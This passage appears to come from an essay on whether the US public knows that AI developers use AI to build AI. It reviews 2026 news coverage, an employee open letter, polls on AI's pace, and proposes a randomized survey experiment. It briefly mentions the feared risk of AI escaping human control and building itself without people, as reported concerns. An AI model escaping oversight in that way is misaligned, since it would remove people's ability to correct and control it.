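By the end of 2026, AI use inside developers was a subject of public discussion. In June, Anthropic's essay on AI building itself spread widely online. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, called the essay "now-viral" and explained recursive self-improvement to readers of Fortune, a general business magazine.

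On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were among the few people who can see AI research automation for themselves, and their letter addressed it specifically. In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of rival companies supported him. In November, the Associated Press covered METR's finding about the pace of Anthropic's research. The same month, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five developers to block further development of the most advanced models, citing company leaders' own warnings, according to Claims Journal.

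Anyone who follows AI news closely could therefore have learned that developers use AI to build AI. Whether other people heard about it is less clear. General news reports often gave the warning without the evidence behind it. Landymore's article, published the day after Anthropic released its figures, linked public fear to an Anthropic researcher's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Three weeks later, Ortutay and Sanders mentioned the proposed slowdown, the risk that AI could escape human control, and data centers. Neither article mentioned how much research AI was already doing.

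Opinion trends don't settle what the public thinks about AI used inside developers, because the polls ask about daily life. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since March. Pew asks about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life", and the share of people who feel more concerned than excited has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. A person could be alarmed by what happens inside Anthropic and still give the same answer about the chatbot on her phone. Pew's latest survey also took place in June, before the September disclosures.

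Poll questions about the speed of AI development are more relevant, and they don't show a jump either. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and in late September AP and NORC found that 64% did. The wording and samples differ, so this isn't good evidence of a decline. But if the September disclosures had greatly alarmed the public, the later figure would probably have been higher.

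Most Americans have probably heard that AI might escape human control, but those who know about AI research automation are probably mostly people who follow the subject. A single well-designed survey question about awareness could prove this wrong.

### Whether more information would change views

The Future of Life Institute found that adults who knew more about current AI were more likely to support strict regulation. Learning about AI may not be the reason for their support. People who already worry about AI may read more about it, and education or political interest could affect both knowledge of AI and support for regulation.

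In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a temporary ban on building more powerful AI changed with the alternative offered, without any new facts. Sixty-three percent of voters chose the ban over no regulation, but only 21% chose it over mandatory guardrails. These answers are consistent, since most voters prefer guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation. But the same voters answered both questions, so the poll wasn't an experiment on the effect of information.

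A proper experiment would assign people at random to two groups. One would read a short, accurate account of how developers use AI in their research, and the other an article on an unrelated subject. Both would then say whether the government should require companies to report on this use. Nobody appears to have published an experiment like this on AI research automation. It would also need a larger sample than most of the polls above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 60% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,470 people in each group:

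(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

Support for safety rules is often already so high that information can't raise it much. Salience has more room to rise, so the experiment should also ask people how important the issue is. It should ask the same people again a month later, because concern that disappears within weeks is unlikely to influence a vote.

Experts' views suggest that information might not change policy preferences much. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping frontier development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% of the public chose one of those two options. The questions aren't the same, but people who know far less about AI research seem at least as willing to slow it down. They may lack a reason to ask for something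 more specific, such as a public record of how much of that research AI does.
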